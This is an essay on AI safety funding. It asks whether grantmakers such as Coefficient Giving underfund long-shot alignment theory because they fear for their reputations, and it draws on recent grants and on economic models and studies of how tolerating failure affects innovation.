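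The two fears can also affect the same AI safety projects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, did much of the early mathematical work on alignment. It has close ties to the rationalist community, a network centred on LessWrong that values following arguments wherever they lead. Moskovitz thought the community's habits allowed views he didn't want to support. Habryka claimed in 2024 that the institute could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy.

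If that was because of the institute's associations, a donor's dislike of a community may have reduced support for a kind of mathematics without anyone worrying about whether the mathematics would work. In that case, the institute would have needed a donor who didn't mind the association, and greater tolerance of failed research would not have helped.

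## Whether long-shot alignment research is underfunded

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute may have lost support for reasons unrelated to its mathematics, so its case is weak evidence about long-shot research in general. The grants themselves are better evidence. If concern for reputation changes what grantmakers fund, they should give long-shot agendas less money than they would if nobody were judging their choices.

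### The argument over ambition

In 2026, Dan Braun complained that job and funding incentives work against ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, disagreed about funding. He agreed about jobs, because many of them are at AI companies, which push people toward whatever problems are important at the moment. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical approach, but couldn't think of an ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more. He thought readers of LessWrong were already too credulous about new ones.

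Shlegeris also thought that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs, had probably been bad for AI safety because the people doing it could have done something more useful. He thought the field's appearance of ambition had made the research worse, and he wished researchers had been more careful about claiming progress toward their grander goals.

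Braun's list of worthwhile ambitious work included some interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematics of idealised agents) and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. Shlegeris pointed out that Byrnes has funding. Braun agreed and said all four directions had some, but guessed that Byrnes could earn more than ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company. They disagreed mainly about how much more valuable ambitious research is than incremental research, and Braun thinks the difference is larger than Shlegeris does.

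Neither of them blamed grantmakers' concern for their reputations. Braun said ambitious proposals are hard to evaluate because they rarely have good short-term milestones, and expected the same problem in almost any field. So someone can believe that funding disfavors ambitious research without believing that any grantmaker is protecting their career.

### Forty million dollars

In the discussion, Max Nadeau, a programme officer at Coefficient according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, quickly recalled about $40 million in "more ambitious" grants that Coefficient had made over the previous year, many of them in the last few months. Each paid for technical research by people trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI who knew LessWrong's writing on it very well. They all used mathematical methods to seek higher-assurance safety, meaning stronger grounds for trusting a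 system than its good behaviour so far.

This was more than Coefficient had spent on its two flagship calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024, and more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund spends. That fund gave about $34 million across all causes in its 2025 round, of which about $29 million (86%) went to AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Nadeau thought the figure set a rough upper bound on how strongly funders' incentives could be working against ambitious research, but didn't think it settled the question or that $40 million was enough. Coefficient wanted to spend more on such work, and Nadeau was trying to make that happen.

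This bound is loose, because it rules out a funder that refuses to support mathematical alignment research but not one that would have spent $200 million if its staff had worried less about failure. The sum is also small, at about 11% of what Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and 4% of what it expects to commit in 2026.

Nadeau's criteria don't quite identify long shots either. Some mathematical projects are likely to produce a modest theorem within a year, and some experiments are very unlikely to work. The criteria also require knowing LessWrong's literature, which excludes a mathematician who has never read it, however ambitious the project. As Nadeau acknowledged, the criteria were reasonable but not the only possible ones.

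### Sorting the grants

Trace, a database run by Manifund, covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding and more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Users can break the money down by cause area, but AI assigned most of the tags, and Manifund warns on *Trace* that they may be inaccurate. Some of the totals are also guesses. Even accurate tags wouldn't help much to separate long shots from incremental research, because a benchmark and an alignment proof both belong to AI safety. Someone would have to estimate each project's chance of success.

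*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* sorted Open Philanthropy's technical grants by topic, mostly based on the grants' names. In 2024, 68% of the $28 million in technical grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Funding for all other technical work fell from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million in 2024.

The split partly reflects which call for proposals was open that year, because most of the evaluation grants came from a single call on benchmarks. It is therefore weaker evidence of a retreat to safe, measurable work than it first appears. The $28 million is also only a sixth of the $168 million that Coefficient reports for 2024, which includes security and fieldbuilding.

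*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) gives the longest history, with 323 documented events such as new organisations, papers and grants. Excluding grants, "foundations and strategy", a category that includes agent foundations, forecasting and philosophical work on global risks, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. But the first period has only nine events and the last has 82, so the category went from about six events to about five while the number of other events grew. The count also depends on what the compiler found, and recent years were easier to document.

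The same collection puts interpretability grants at about $1 million, which is implausibly low. A likely reason is that funders often support a whole organisation, and nobody records how much of the money its interpretability team spends.

Recent large grants are easier to classify. The table covers the four AI safety grants that Coefficient Giving singled out in September 2026. A grant counts as theory-led if its recipient mainly seeks mathematical or other principled reasons to trust an AI system.

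| Recipient | Amount | Main work | Theory-led? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160M | Alignment theory, with experiments and automation | Yes |
| Redwood Research | over $70M | Controlling AI systems and studying their deception | No |
| Epoch AI | $68M | Data, benchmarks and the economics of AI | No |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10M | Bringing mathematicians into AI safety | Yes |

By this classification, about 55% of the money is theory-led, but without Resolution the share would be 7%. Coefficient chose these examples for an announcement about how ambitious it had become, so they are not a fair sample of its grants. At most, they show that one decision can greatly change the portfolio.

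### What Resolution is betting on

Resolution, originally called Sequent, is a nonprofit founded in June 2026. Geoffrey Irving left his job as chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute to lead it. Researchers from the institute's alignment team and the staff of Timaeus, a small research group, also joined. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders describe its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail", and say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

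One bet is on asymptotic guarantees, which would prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training continues for long enough on enough data. Theorists have proved results of this kind for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove them under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

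Timaeus also bet on understanding how a network's abilities and habits form during training. It used singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. Its founders expect partial successes to combine. For example, researchers might learn when to intervene in training from learning theory and what to change from work on supervising AI systems.

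The organisation also wants AI to do much of the research. Its founders argue that theory makes this automation safer because researchers can check ideas with both proofs and experiments, and so reject more results that only look like progress.

Coefficient guaranteed $108 million of the grant. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Neither condition requires a particular research result. The process took six weeks from the first conversation, and Coefficient is the only funder so far.

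This grant is the clearest counterexample to the idea that AI safety funders won't back long shots. It equals 46% of what Coefficient committed to this part of its work in 2025, and the recipients say that all of their ideas might fail.

### Whether famous founders make a long shot safe

The grant may still have been fairly safe for the people who recommended it. Irving played an important early role in developing the main technique companies use to align their models, and led teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Resolution cites its leaders' scientific reputations as a reason to expect it can attract top theorists.

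The earlier worked example shows why founders' fame might matter to a grantmaker. In that example, a failed long shot lowered the overseer's belief that the grantmaker was skilled to 0.48, just below the 0.50 needed to keep discretion. Suppose instead that the founders are so well known that any grantmaker would have found them, and the project has a 6% chance of success whoever recommends it. The outcome is then no evidence of the grantmaker's skill, so the belief stays at 0.50 even if the project fails. The grantmaker is certain to keep discretion after the famous long shot, compared with an 80% chance after the safe grant and 6% after an obscure long shot.

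Pooling many bets in one organisation also protects a grantmaker's reputation. Suppose Resolution pursues eight independent agendas, each with a 10% chance of success. There is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds, so the grant will probably look like a success. A grantmaker who funded the same research through eight separate grants would probably have seven or eight failures to explain. Resolution also considers it useful to discover obstacles that show why alignment is hard, so even a disappointing result could justify the money.

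Support from senior staff also helps. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, publicly called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". After saying that, Berger could hardly blame one junior officer if the research failed.

The grant fits the reputational hypothesis, if that means grantmakers avoid obscure long shots. But a grantmaker who cared only about results might have made the same grant, because founders with a record of important discoveries are more likely to make another. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how Coefficient treats equally promising proposals from unknown people.

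Timaeus was once closer to that position. According to Manifund, early public comments from two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped it raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. So the people who took the early risk on this part of Resolution were different from those who later made the $160 million grant.

The same question applies to Tsimerman's institute. Hemmadi (2026) reported in September that Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, would be scientific director of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will develop methods to "put numbers onto the risks" of AI. Tsimerman got an answer within 12 days, and a less famous mathematician with the same plan might have waited longer.

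### Project Tailwind

In September 2026 Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. It is using talent scouts too, and paying a bounty for referrals that lead to a successful founder, according to Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*. The table summarises the three grant sizes described in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

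| Stage | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2M | Testing an idea and building a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2M–$20M | Launching an organisation over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20M–$200M or more | A world-class founding team, or an organisation with a strong record |

Coefficient expects the largest projects to have "a meaningful likelihood of success", and it is unclear whether a 2% chance would count. This expectation need not rule out long shots, because a good result from an early grant can raise an idea's odds before a large one is considered. Suppose an idea has a 2% chance of working, and a $1 million trial has a 10% chance of going well. If the idea can work only when the trial goes well, a good trial raises its chance to 20%, and Coefficient could then fund it on a larger scale.

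That arrangement depends on trials being informative, and in alignment theory they often aren't. Coefficient warns founders that they will get limited feedback and may spend years working toward an outcome that is nearly impossible to measure.

"Ambitious" also means something different here from what Braun meant. Coefficient compares the institutions it wants with aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Founding an AI auditor is ambitious because it is a large and difficult project, but the auditor would probably produce useful audits within a few years. Tailwind could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars without funding much long-shot research.

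### Other reasons for a cautious portfolio

If funders do give little to long shots, fear for their reputations is only one possible reason. The explanations in the table make different predictions.

| Explanation | Which projects should get money | What should lead to more long-shot grants |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers fear for their reputations | Incremental research, and long shots by famous people | Anonymity or job security |
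| Powerful AI may arrive soon | Anything that could pay off quickly, including quick long shots | Evidence that there is more time |
| There are few good proposals | Nearly every good long shot that applies | More researchers with good plans |
| Few people can judge the proposals | Topics that current staff understand | Hiring or consulting specialists |
| AI companies pay more | Work by people who will accept lower pay | Higher salaries |
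| Grantmakers think incremental work is worth more | Incremental research, whoever is watching | Better arguments or results |

A donor's dislike of a subject, as in Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas, would be a further explanation.

A grantmaker who expects powerful AI soon has a good reason to prefer quicker work, because a long shot that needs ten years is useless if the AI arrives first. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for transformative AI within a few years, though its other teams plan for a range of dates. But short timelines can favour a fast long shot as easily as a modest experiment, and they were one of Resolution's reasons for wanting money quickly.

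Funders may be receiving too few good proposals. According to lukeprog, Coefficient closed an open call so that its staff could spend time finding founders to fill the gaps that applicants weren't filling. There are plenty of applicants, though. UK AISI, the British government institute behind the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. The judges considered both innovation and feasibility, so the low success rate doesn't show whether they rejected good long shots or bad ones.

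Grantmakers also influence what people propose. A technical grantmaker at Coefficient wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that most of the job is getting better proposals, partly by pitching research agendas to promising people and steering applicants toward more ambitious plans. A grantmaker who never asks for theory will receive less of it. One critic of Open Philanthropy said that many promising people would have preferred to work on theory but did other research because that was where the jobs were. The critic had recently met two who had more or less burned out as a result. If that was typical, earlier funding decisions partly caused the shortage of proposals.

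The best evidence that a shortage of evaluators limits funding for long-shot research comes from Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered about $40 million for technical research in early 2025. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew. It starred eight favourites, seven of them mainly experimental. It warned that the bar would be high for three areas: more transparent AI architectures, conceptual work on AI risk, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence".

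Coefficient Giving's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP Research Areas*, gave two reasons for the high bar on moonshots. The area had "failed to make clear progress", and the funder might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The guide advised applicants who could work in another area to do so. Moonshot applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field with little feedback, and had to show some opportunity to test their ideas against the real world. Those who passed might at first get only a three- or six-month planning grant.

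The second reason is probably sincere, because a grantmaker who wanted to look skilled would be unlikely to admit that they couldn't judge a proposal. But lack of expertise and concern for reputation can reinforce each other. A grantmaker who doesn't understand a proof can't defend it to a manager, so they have more to fear if it fails.

People in the Braun discussion disagreed about how scarce evaluators are. One thought that only a few dozen people could seriously assess the most ambitious proposals, and would ideally use the same 10 to 20 people for everything. Another said that leading interpretability researchers could assess far more proposals than they are asked to. If that's right, funders could relieve some of the shortage by asking these researchers more often.

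A funder can't support an agenda if the only people able to pursue it have taken better-paid jobs at AI companies. Resolution will pay well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer, though it won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. Coefficient Giving also tells Tailwind founders to budget for competitive salaries. Low pay outside the companies should reduce incremental research as well, but probably by less. A company can use someone who measures a monitor's error rate, and can publish the result. A theorist who joins may have to change subject, which is the bias that Shlegeris accepted.

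**Doubts about the research.** Shlegeris publicly gave reasons for not wanting more agent foundations or deep learning theory, and there is no sign that he privately viewed them more favourably. He isn't neutral, because his organisation does mostly experimental work and Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million for it. But people usually choose the work they think is most useful, so his job may reflect his opinion rather than cause it.

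Past failures are a common reason for such doubts. In another online argument, a researcher who had benefited from early-career support said that grantmakers had tried funding newcomers with new alignment ideas many times and had yet to see field-changing research. The researcher thought this justified only a small change of opinion, since everyone already knew the odds were low. How large the change should be depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a grantmaker thinks success rates of 2% and 0.2% are equally likely for such projects. After ten failures, the chance that the higher rate is right falls only from 50% to 45%, so giving up then would be an overreaction. After 50 failures, it falls to 29%.

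### What AI's mathematical results change

In its early 2025 guide, Coefficient preferred experiments to mathematics wherever an experiment could answer the question. Since then, AI has become much better at mathematics. Resolution gives the example of AI disproving the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, according to Hemmadi, Tsimerman praised an OpenAI model's result on a geometry problem he had also tried to solve.

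How much faster mathematics improves the odds of a theoretical agenda depends on where the agenda was likely to fail. Suppose success requires three things. The researchers must choose definitions that fit real AI systems (a 20% chance), prove the theorem (20%), and get companies to use the result in time (50%). The agenda then has a 2% chance of success. If AI raises the chance of finding the proof to 80%, the agenda's chance of success rises to 8%. The chance that ten such agendas would all fail falls from 82% to 43%. Even if AI could prove anything true, each agenda would have only a 10% chance of success, because the definitions might still be wrong and companies might still ignore the theorem.

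Resolution's founders make a similar point about definitions, which they think may be the hardest part of mathematics. They expect their own theorems to describe simplified versions of real systems, so even a formally checked proof will need experimental support. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues' worry that researchers may miss some of an AI's mistakes.

Quicker proofs could also make theoretical research look like incremental research to a cautious grantmaker, while its chance of achieving its main aim stayed low. A team that produces several theorems a year gives an overseer results to review, even if none of them makes AI safe.

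This complicates any comparison over time. If Coefficient funds much more theory in 2026 than in 2024, it may have become less afraid of failure, but it may also have noticed that theory now works better, or it may be spending more because it has far more money.

### How much would be enough

Long-shot research is underfunded if the best long-shot proposal that funders turn down would do more good, for the same money, than the worst incremental project they accept. The share of money that goes to long shots doesn't show whether this is true.

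Suppose the value of each kind of research grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so each extra dollar does a little less good than the one before. If incremental research does three times as much good as long-shot research for the same budget, the best split gives long shots 10% of the money. If it does only 1.5 times as much good, they should get 31%. A 10% share could therefore be right or much too small, depending on that ratio, which Braun and Shlegeris would dispute.

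Costs also distort the comparison, because an experimental team may need a lot of computing power, while a theorist mostly needs a salary. If a theorist costs $250,000 a year, Nadeau's $40 million would pay for 160 of them for a year, and it might be hard to find that many with good ideas.

Some unlikely approaches may also be worth funding even if each one looks worse than the standard approach. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that if the dominant methods stop working as AI improves, the field will need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from outside the companies. An unrelated theory might still work in circumstances where a tenth experiment on the same method would probably fail along with the other nine. The value of funding that theory therefore depends partly on what everyone else is funding.

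Whether long-shot research is underfunded is a separate question from why funders choose the projects they do. Long shots could be underfunded because nobody can evaluate them, even if no grantmaker worried about their reputation. They could also be adequately funded despite cautious grantmakers, if a few donors willing to take risks made up the difference.

### Separating reputation from belief

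The most direct test would compare what the same person funds with and without an overseer. A close example is the anonymous grantmaker who wrote *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*. This person made a fortune in cryptocurrency, gave most of it away, and now also distributes a private donor's money through Lightcone Commons. They favour ambitious theory and avoid most work on evaluations, interpretability and AI control. They complain that large funders give large sums to prestigious projects that are easy to assess, while some of the best cheap projects get nothing.

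The same taste seems to have guided both kinds of giving, which suggests that the grantmaker acted on belief rather than concern for reputation. But the donor presumably chose this grantmaker for that taste, so a wish to please the donor would also favor long shots. The grantmaker is anonymous to the public but will reveal their identity to people who are seriously interested in providing money. One commenter also warned that other funders may have passed over a project because they saw a flaw. Anyone looking for neglected projects needs to allow for that, even when giving their own money.

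Personal donations by professional grantmakers would be an imperfect test for another reason. Grantmakers might give more boldly with their own money even if they had no fear for their reputation at work. Someone at Coefficient who gives $5,000 of their own to an obscure theorist may believe that the theorist should get $5,000 and that most of Coefficient's billion should go elsewhere. They may also give to whatever their employer doesn't cover.

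In a better test, each grantmaker could divide an imaginary $1 million among ten real proposals twice, once knowing that their manager would see the answer and once knowing that nobody could trace it to them. Using two similar sets of proposals, randomly assigned to the rounds, would stop people from simply repeating their first answer. Long shots should get more money in the anonymous round if reputation matters, and about the same in both rounds if grantmakers sincerely prefer incremental work.

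The test wouldn't need many people. If 20 grantmakers took part and the difference between each person's two answers had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. A shift from 15% of the money to 25% would then probably be noticeable. An imaginary budget might not worry people much, though, so for the first round to feel real, a manager would have to use the named answers when judging them.

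Anonymity could also make people careless. A grantmaker whom nobody can blame might pick the grandest idea without checking it. To test for this, specialists could rate the long shots chosen in each round without knowing which round they came from. If those from the anonymous round were rated as highly as the others, carelessness probably wouldn't explain the difference.

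## Changing how grantmakers are judged

If grantmakers fund fewer long shots when a manager is watching, their funder could leave them in charge and change how the manager judges them. The manager could judge many grants together, wait several years before judging, or judge the grantmaker's reasons instead of the results. Each of these changes also makes it easier for a grantmaker with poor judgement to keep their job.

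### Judging many grants together

An overseer could judge a grantmaker by their whole portfolio, much as investors judge a venture fund by its total return. In the earlier worked example, the overseer judged a single grant, and the grantmaker kept discretion if the overseer's belief in their skill ended at 0.5 or higher. Suppose the overseer instead waits for the results of 30 independent grants.

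A skilled grantmaker succeeds with 90% of safe grants and an unskilled one with 70%. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that the grantmaker is skilled by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If the odds start even, 25 successes and 5 failures raise them to about 2.2 to 1 in favour of skill, but 24 successes and 6 failures leave them below even. A grantmaker who makes 30 safe grants is therefore more likely to be skilled than unskilled only if at most 5 of them fail.

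If long shots succeed 10% of the time for a skilled grantmaker and 2% of the time for an unskilled one, each success multiplies the odds that a grantmaker is skilled by 5, and each failure multiplies them by about 0.92. A grantmaker who funds 30 long shots therefore needs at least 2 successes for the record to be evidence of skill.

| Grants judged together | Discretion kept with safe grants | Discretion kept with long shots |
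|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 6% |
| 5 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 44% | 42% |
| 30 | 50% | 47% |

Most of the gap is gone by the tenth grant. With one grant, the grantmaker switched to the safe option once discretion was worth more than about 0.54 units. With 30 grants, discretion would have to be worth about 360 units before the grantmaker switched, ten times the expected value of all 30 long shots.

Grantmakers may not welcome being judged on 30 grants instead of one, because their chance of keeping discretion with safe grants would fall from 80% to 50%. When judged on a single safe grant, 70% of unskilled grantmakers pass. Only 8% of them would pass with 30 safe grants, and 12% with 30 long shots. Skilled grantmakers would pass 93% of the time with 30 safe grants and 82% with 30 long shots.

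The donor has to wait for this accuracy, and an unskilled grantmaker keeps making grants in the meantime. An unskilled grantmaker's 30 long shots produce 12 units of value on average, compared with 36 for a randomly chosen grantmaker's. Someone who makes five grants a year would need six years to reach 30, and the last results might come years later. A grantmaker who puts most of a budget into one organisation has very few results to average.

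The calculation also assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently. Suppose all 30 projects rely on the same idea about how neural networks learn, and that idea has a 50% chance of being right. If it's wrong, every project fails. If it's right, each project's chance of success doubles, to 20% for a skilled grantmaker and 4% for an unskilled one. Each grant's overall chance of success is unchanged, but the grantmaker's chance of keeping discretion falls from 47% to about 23%.

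An overseer who could find out that the shared idea was wrong could judge the grantmaker better. All 30 projects would have failed whoever chose them, so the overseer would have no reason to think less of the grantmaker. This would raise the grantmaker's chance of keeping discretion to about 73%. That assumes nobody could have been expected to spot the mistake beforehand. Otherwise, backing the same idea 30 times would be a sign of poor judgement.

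Pooling works less well when successes are very rare. If skilled grantmakers succeed with 1% of their long shots and unskilled ones with 0.2%, a grantmaker with a portfolio of 30 has only a 16% chance of keeping discretion, even though a single success would now be enough. It would take about 300 grants to bring the chance back to 46%. The Long-Term Future Fund made more grants than that, but several managers shared them, and most were too small to pay for a large agenda. Pooling therefore helps most with projects that have perhaps a one in ten chance of success, and least with the extreme long shots that some people in the field most want funded.

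### Tolerating early failure

An overseer can also promise to ignore early results. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) modelled an employee who works for two periods and can repeat a familiar method, try a new one or shirk. The new method is less likely to work at first, but trying it shows whether it is worth using again.

Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and a new method that succeeds once has an 80% chance of succeeding again. If the new method fails, the employee can go back to the familiar one. Manso's formula implies that the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least 38%, because the employee can use the first result to choose a method for the second period.

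Now suppose the employer dismisses anyone who fails in the first period. An employee who wants as many successes as possible will try the new method only if its initial chance of success is at least 42%, and one who only wants to keep the job will require at least 50%. Neither would try a method with a 40% chance, although trying it would probably give better results over the two periods.

The best contract for encouraging new methods tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Rewarding early success would mostly encourage the familiar method, which is more likely to produce it. Manso also found that the employee needs job security, a long-term promise from the employer and prompt feedback. For example, a grantmaker might hear after a year that a project looks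 weak, but know that it won't affect their budget until year five.

In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal pushes people toward familiar methods but also stops them from shirking, and either effect can be larger. The model therefore doesn't imply that funders should never dismiss anyone.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested these ideas in experiments with 379 people. In the main experiment, participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best location was the school, but moving there paid off only if the participant also changed the price and much of the recipe.

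| How the experimenters paid participants | Ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| The same, but a poor first half ended the experiment, with compensation | 65% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| The same as the first row, but a poor first half ended the experiment, without compensation | 45% |
| Half of profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

Participants on the fixed wage lost no pay if they failed, yet they did worse than those promised a share of the profits from the second half. They explored a lot but less systematically, and 55% of them kept careful records of their choices and profits, compared with 82% of the profit-sharing group. Tolerating failure seems to work better when success is rewarded later.

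The threat of an early end nearly cancelled the benefit of ignoring early profits. Compensation restored part of that benefit, so a funder that might dismiss a grantmaker could reduce the grantmaker's caution by promising a year's salary. But participants saw their profits after every round and finished in about an hour. A grantmaker in alignment theory might finish the protected period without learning anything about which projects were working.

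### Scientists with patient funders

The best-known evidence from real research concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder of biomedical science. HHMI tolerates early failure and gives its investigators great freedom to change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had shorter review cycles and defined aims, and a failed project made renewal harder.

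Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared how the work of HHMI investigators and accomplished scientists who relied on NIH funding changed over time. They gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI group. HHMI support was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that ranked lower by citations than anything they had written before their appointment.

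Azoulay and colleagues took the extra flops as a sign of greater risk-taking. But the number of flops grew slightly less than the total number of papers, so flops did not become a larger share of the HHMI scientists' work. The shift toward exceptional papers is more striking, but it would also appear if HHMI were simply good at spotting people about to do exceptional work. Matching can account for scientists' past publications and prizes, but not for a brilliant plan that HHMI's reviewers saw and that wasn't in their publication record.

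HHMI is more patient than NIH, but its awards are also larger and longer, with fewer restrictions. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, point out that it's hard to say which of these differences produced the effect. The science blog Nintil suggested that the effect might be too large to be true, and questioned whether a programme for a small elite could work on a larger scale.

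Myers and Tham asked American professors how a hypothetical grant would change their research, varying its size and length at random. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they already had tenure. Realistic changes of about 15–30% in a grant's size or length altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The professors were predicting their own behavior, and they might underestimate how much seven secure years would change their habits. Still, the result suggests that a long review period does little to encourage risk-taking by someone who could lose their job in the meantime.

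HHMI protects scientists whose experiments fail, but not necessarily the officials who chose those scientists, so the study is only indirect evidence about grantmakers. Long grants might also delay judgment of grantmakers, which would protect them equally whether they chose well or badly.

### Tenure and term limits

In *Inducing Leaders to Take Risky Decisions*, Aghion and Jackson (2016) use General George McClellan as an example of a leader who needs encouragement to act rather than to work harder. In January 1862, Abraham Lincoln complained that if McClellan wasn't going to use his army, Lincoln would like to borrow it.

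The leader in the model cares only about keeping the job and doesn't know whether they are competent. In each period the leader can act or do nothing. Acting may help or hurt the overseer, and only acting shows, over time, whether the leader can tell good opportunities from bad ones.

If the overseer decides again each period whether to keep the leader, a leader who does nothing always looks as good as an untested replacement. Replacing people has drawbacks, so the overseer keeps the leader, and the leader learns to do nothing. When everyone's choices depend only on current beliefs about competence, the overseer can end up worse off than if they replaced every leader after one period, because a leader who is certain to be replaced has no reason to be cautious.

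An overseer who can make binding promises has two better options. They can guarantee the leader's job whatever happens, or they can dismiss leaders who act and fail, along with a random selection of those who do nothing, so that inaction is no safer than action.

The choice depends on how much the overseer loses by replacing a leader. Suppose there are two periods and half of all leaders are competent. A competent leader judges an opportunity correctly 90% of the time, and an incompetent one only half the time. A successful action gains 1 unit and a failed one loses 1.2. Aghion and Jackson's formula implies that the overseer should guarantee leaders their jobs if replacing one loses more than about 0.07 units. If it loses less, the overseer should dismiss everyone who fails, and 30% of those who do nothing in the first period.

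By that reasoning, a funder that struggles to hire, as Coefficient does, should lean toward job security. Random dismissal would also be hard to defend, because the funder would sometimes have to fire a grantmaker for making no long-shot grants in a year when none of the proposals deserved one.

An overseer with a longer horizon and enough patience can get close to the ideal result by using a trial period followed by permanent tenure. In one version, the leader must make a fixed number of risky decisions by a certain date and succeed in a large enough share of them. The number is fixed because a leader who was doing badly would otherwise keep making risky decisions to improve their record. A funder could ask a new grantmaker to make 30 long-shot grants and offer a permanent post to anyone with at least two successes. In the worked example, about one in eight of those who passed would be unskilled,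 and the funder could not remove them.

The trial would have to be long. Suppose an overseer dismisses a grantmaker once the probability that they are skilled falls below one third. One failed safe grant would lead to dismissal, but it would take nine failed long shots in a row to do the same. Even a skilled grantmaker has a 39% chance of failing nine long shots in a row, so a short trial would remove many skilled people.

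Term limits require a weaker promise, because the overseer commits only to letting everyone go by a certain date. Aghion and Jackson found that the best limit is at least as long as the overseer would keep a leader who had failed every time. Up to that length, leaders have no reason to fear failure. In *On Inducing Agents with Term Limits to Take Appropriate Risk*, Dutta and Yanni (2017) found that a two-period limit helps considerably when the overseer can't commit to a policy on whom to keep. However, with term limits the funder also loses its best grantmakers and their knowledge of the field.

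The model fits grantmaking only in part. In the model, leaders don't care what happens after they leave, but a grantmaker on a three-year contract will soon need another job and may want a record that is easy to explain. The model's safe choice also doesn't test the leader's ability, unlike the safe grant in the worked example. Finally, a funder needs its donor's continued support to keep its promises. Coefficient could offer someone ten years of discretion, but the offer would be worth little if the donor stopped giving after three. A donor could make the promise more believable by handing over several years' money at the start.

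### Judging the reasons for a grant

Overseers can judge a grant by the reasons for making it, without waiting for its result. In 2016, Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based giving", in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. It was willing to support projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough.

Open Philanthropy was encouraged by past philanthropic successes. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick had funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. It acknowledged that these examples might reflect survivorship bias, since people remember the bets that succeeded.

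The policy also addressed a concern related to reputation. Open Philanthropy worried that staff would avoid grants that seemed too complicated to justify publicly, so it let them argue for grants in internal documents. Other employees wrote the public explanations later, once senior staff had approved the basic idea.

In Open Philanthropy's ideal example, a trusted specialist proposes something that sounds strange but, when questioned, proves to have thought carefully about how it could fail. Judging grants this way gives a grantmaker credit for knowing the objections to a long shot, even if it later fails. It also rewards people who are good at answering questions. Open Philanthropy accepted that hits-based giving would sometimes look overconfident and underinformed, and that it carried a real risk of being both.

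The 2016 policy is a statement of intent, and doesn't show how many of the grants really had less than a 10% chance.

### Recording forecasts

A written case is easier to judge later if it includes probabilities. Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains that a grantmaker could add forecasts to the internal case for a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would open offices in two more countries. After the deadline, the grantmaker marked each forecast true or false, and a dashboard showed how often events they had called 70% likely had happened.

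By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of the 1,345 that were ready to check, they had marked 743 as true or false. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy scored 0.217.

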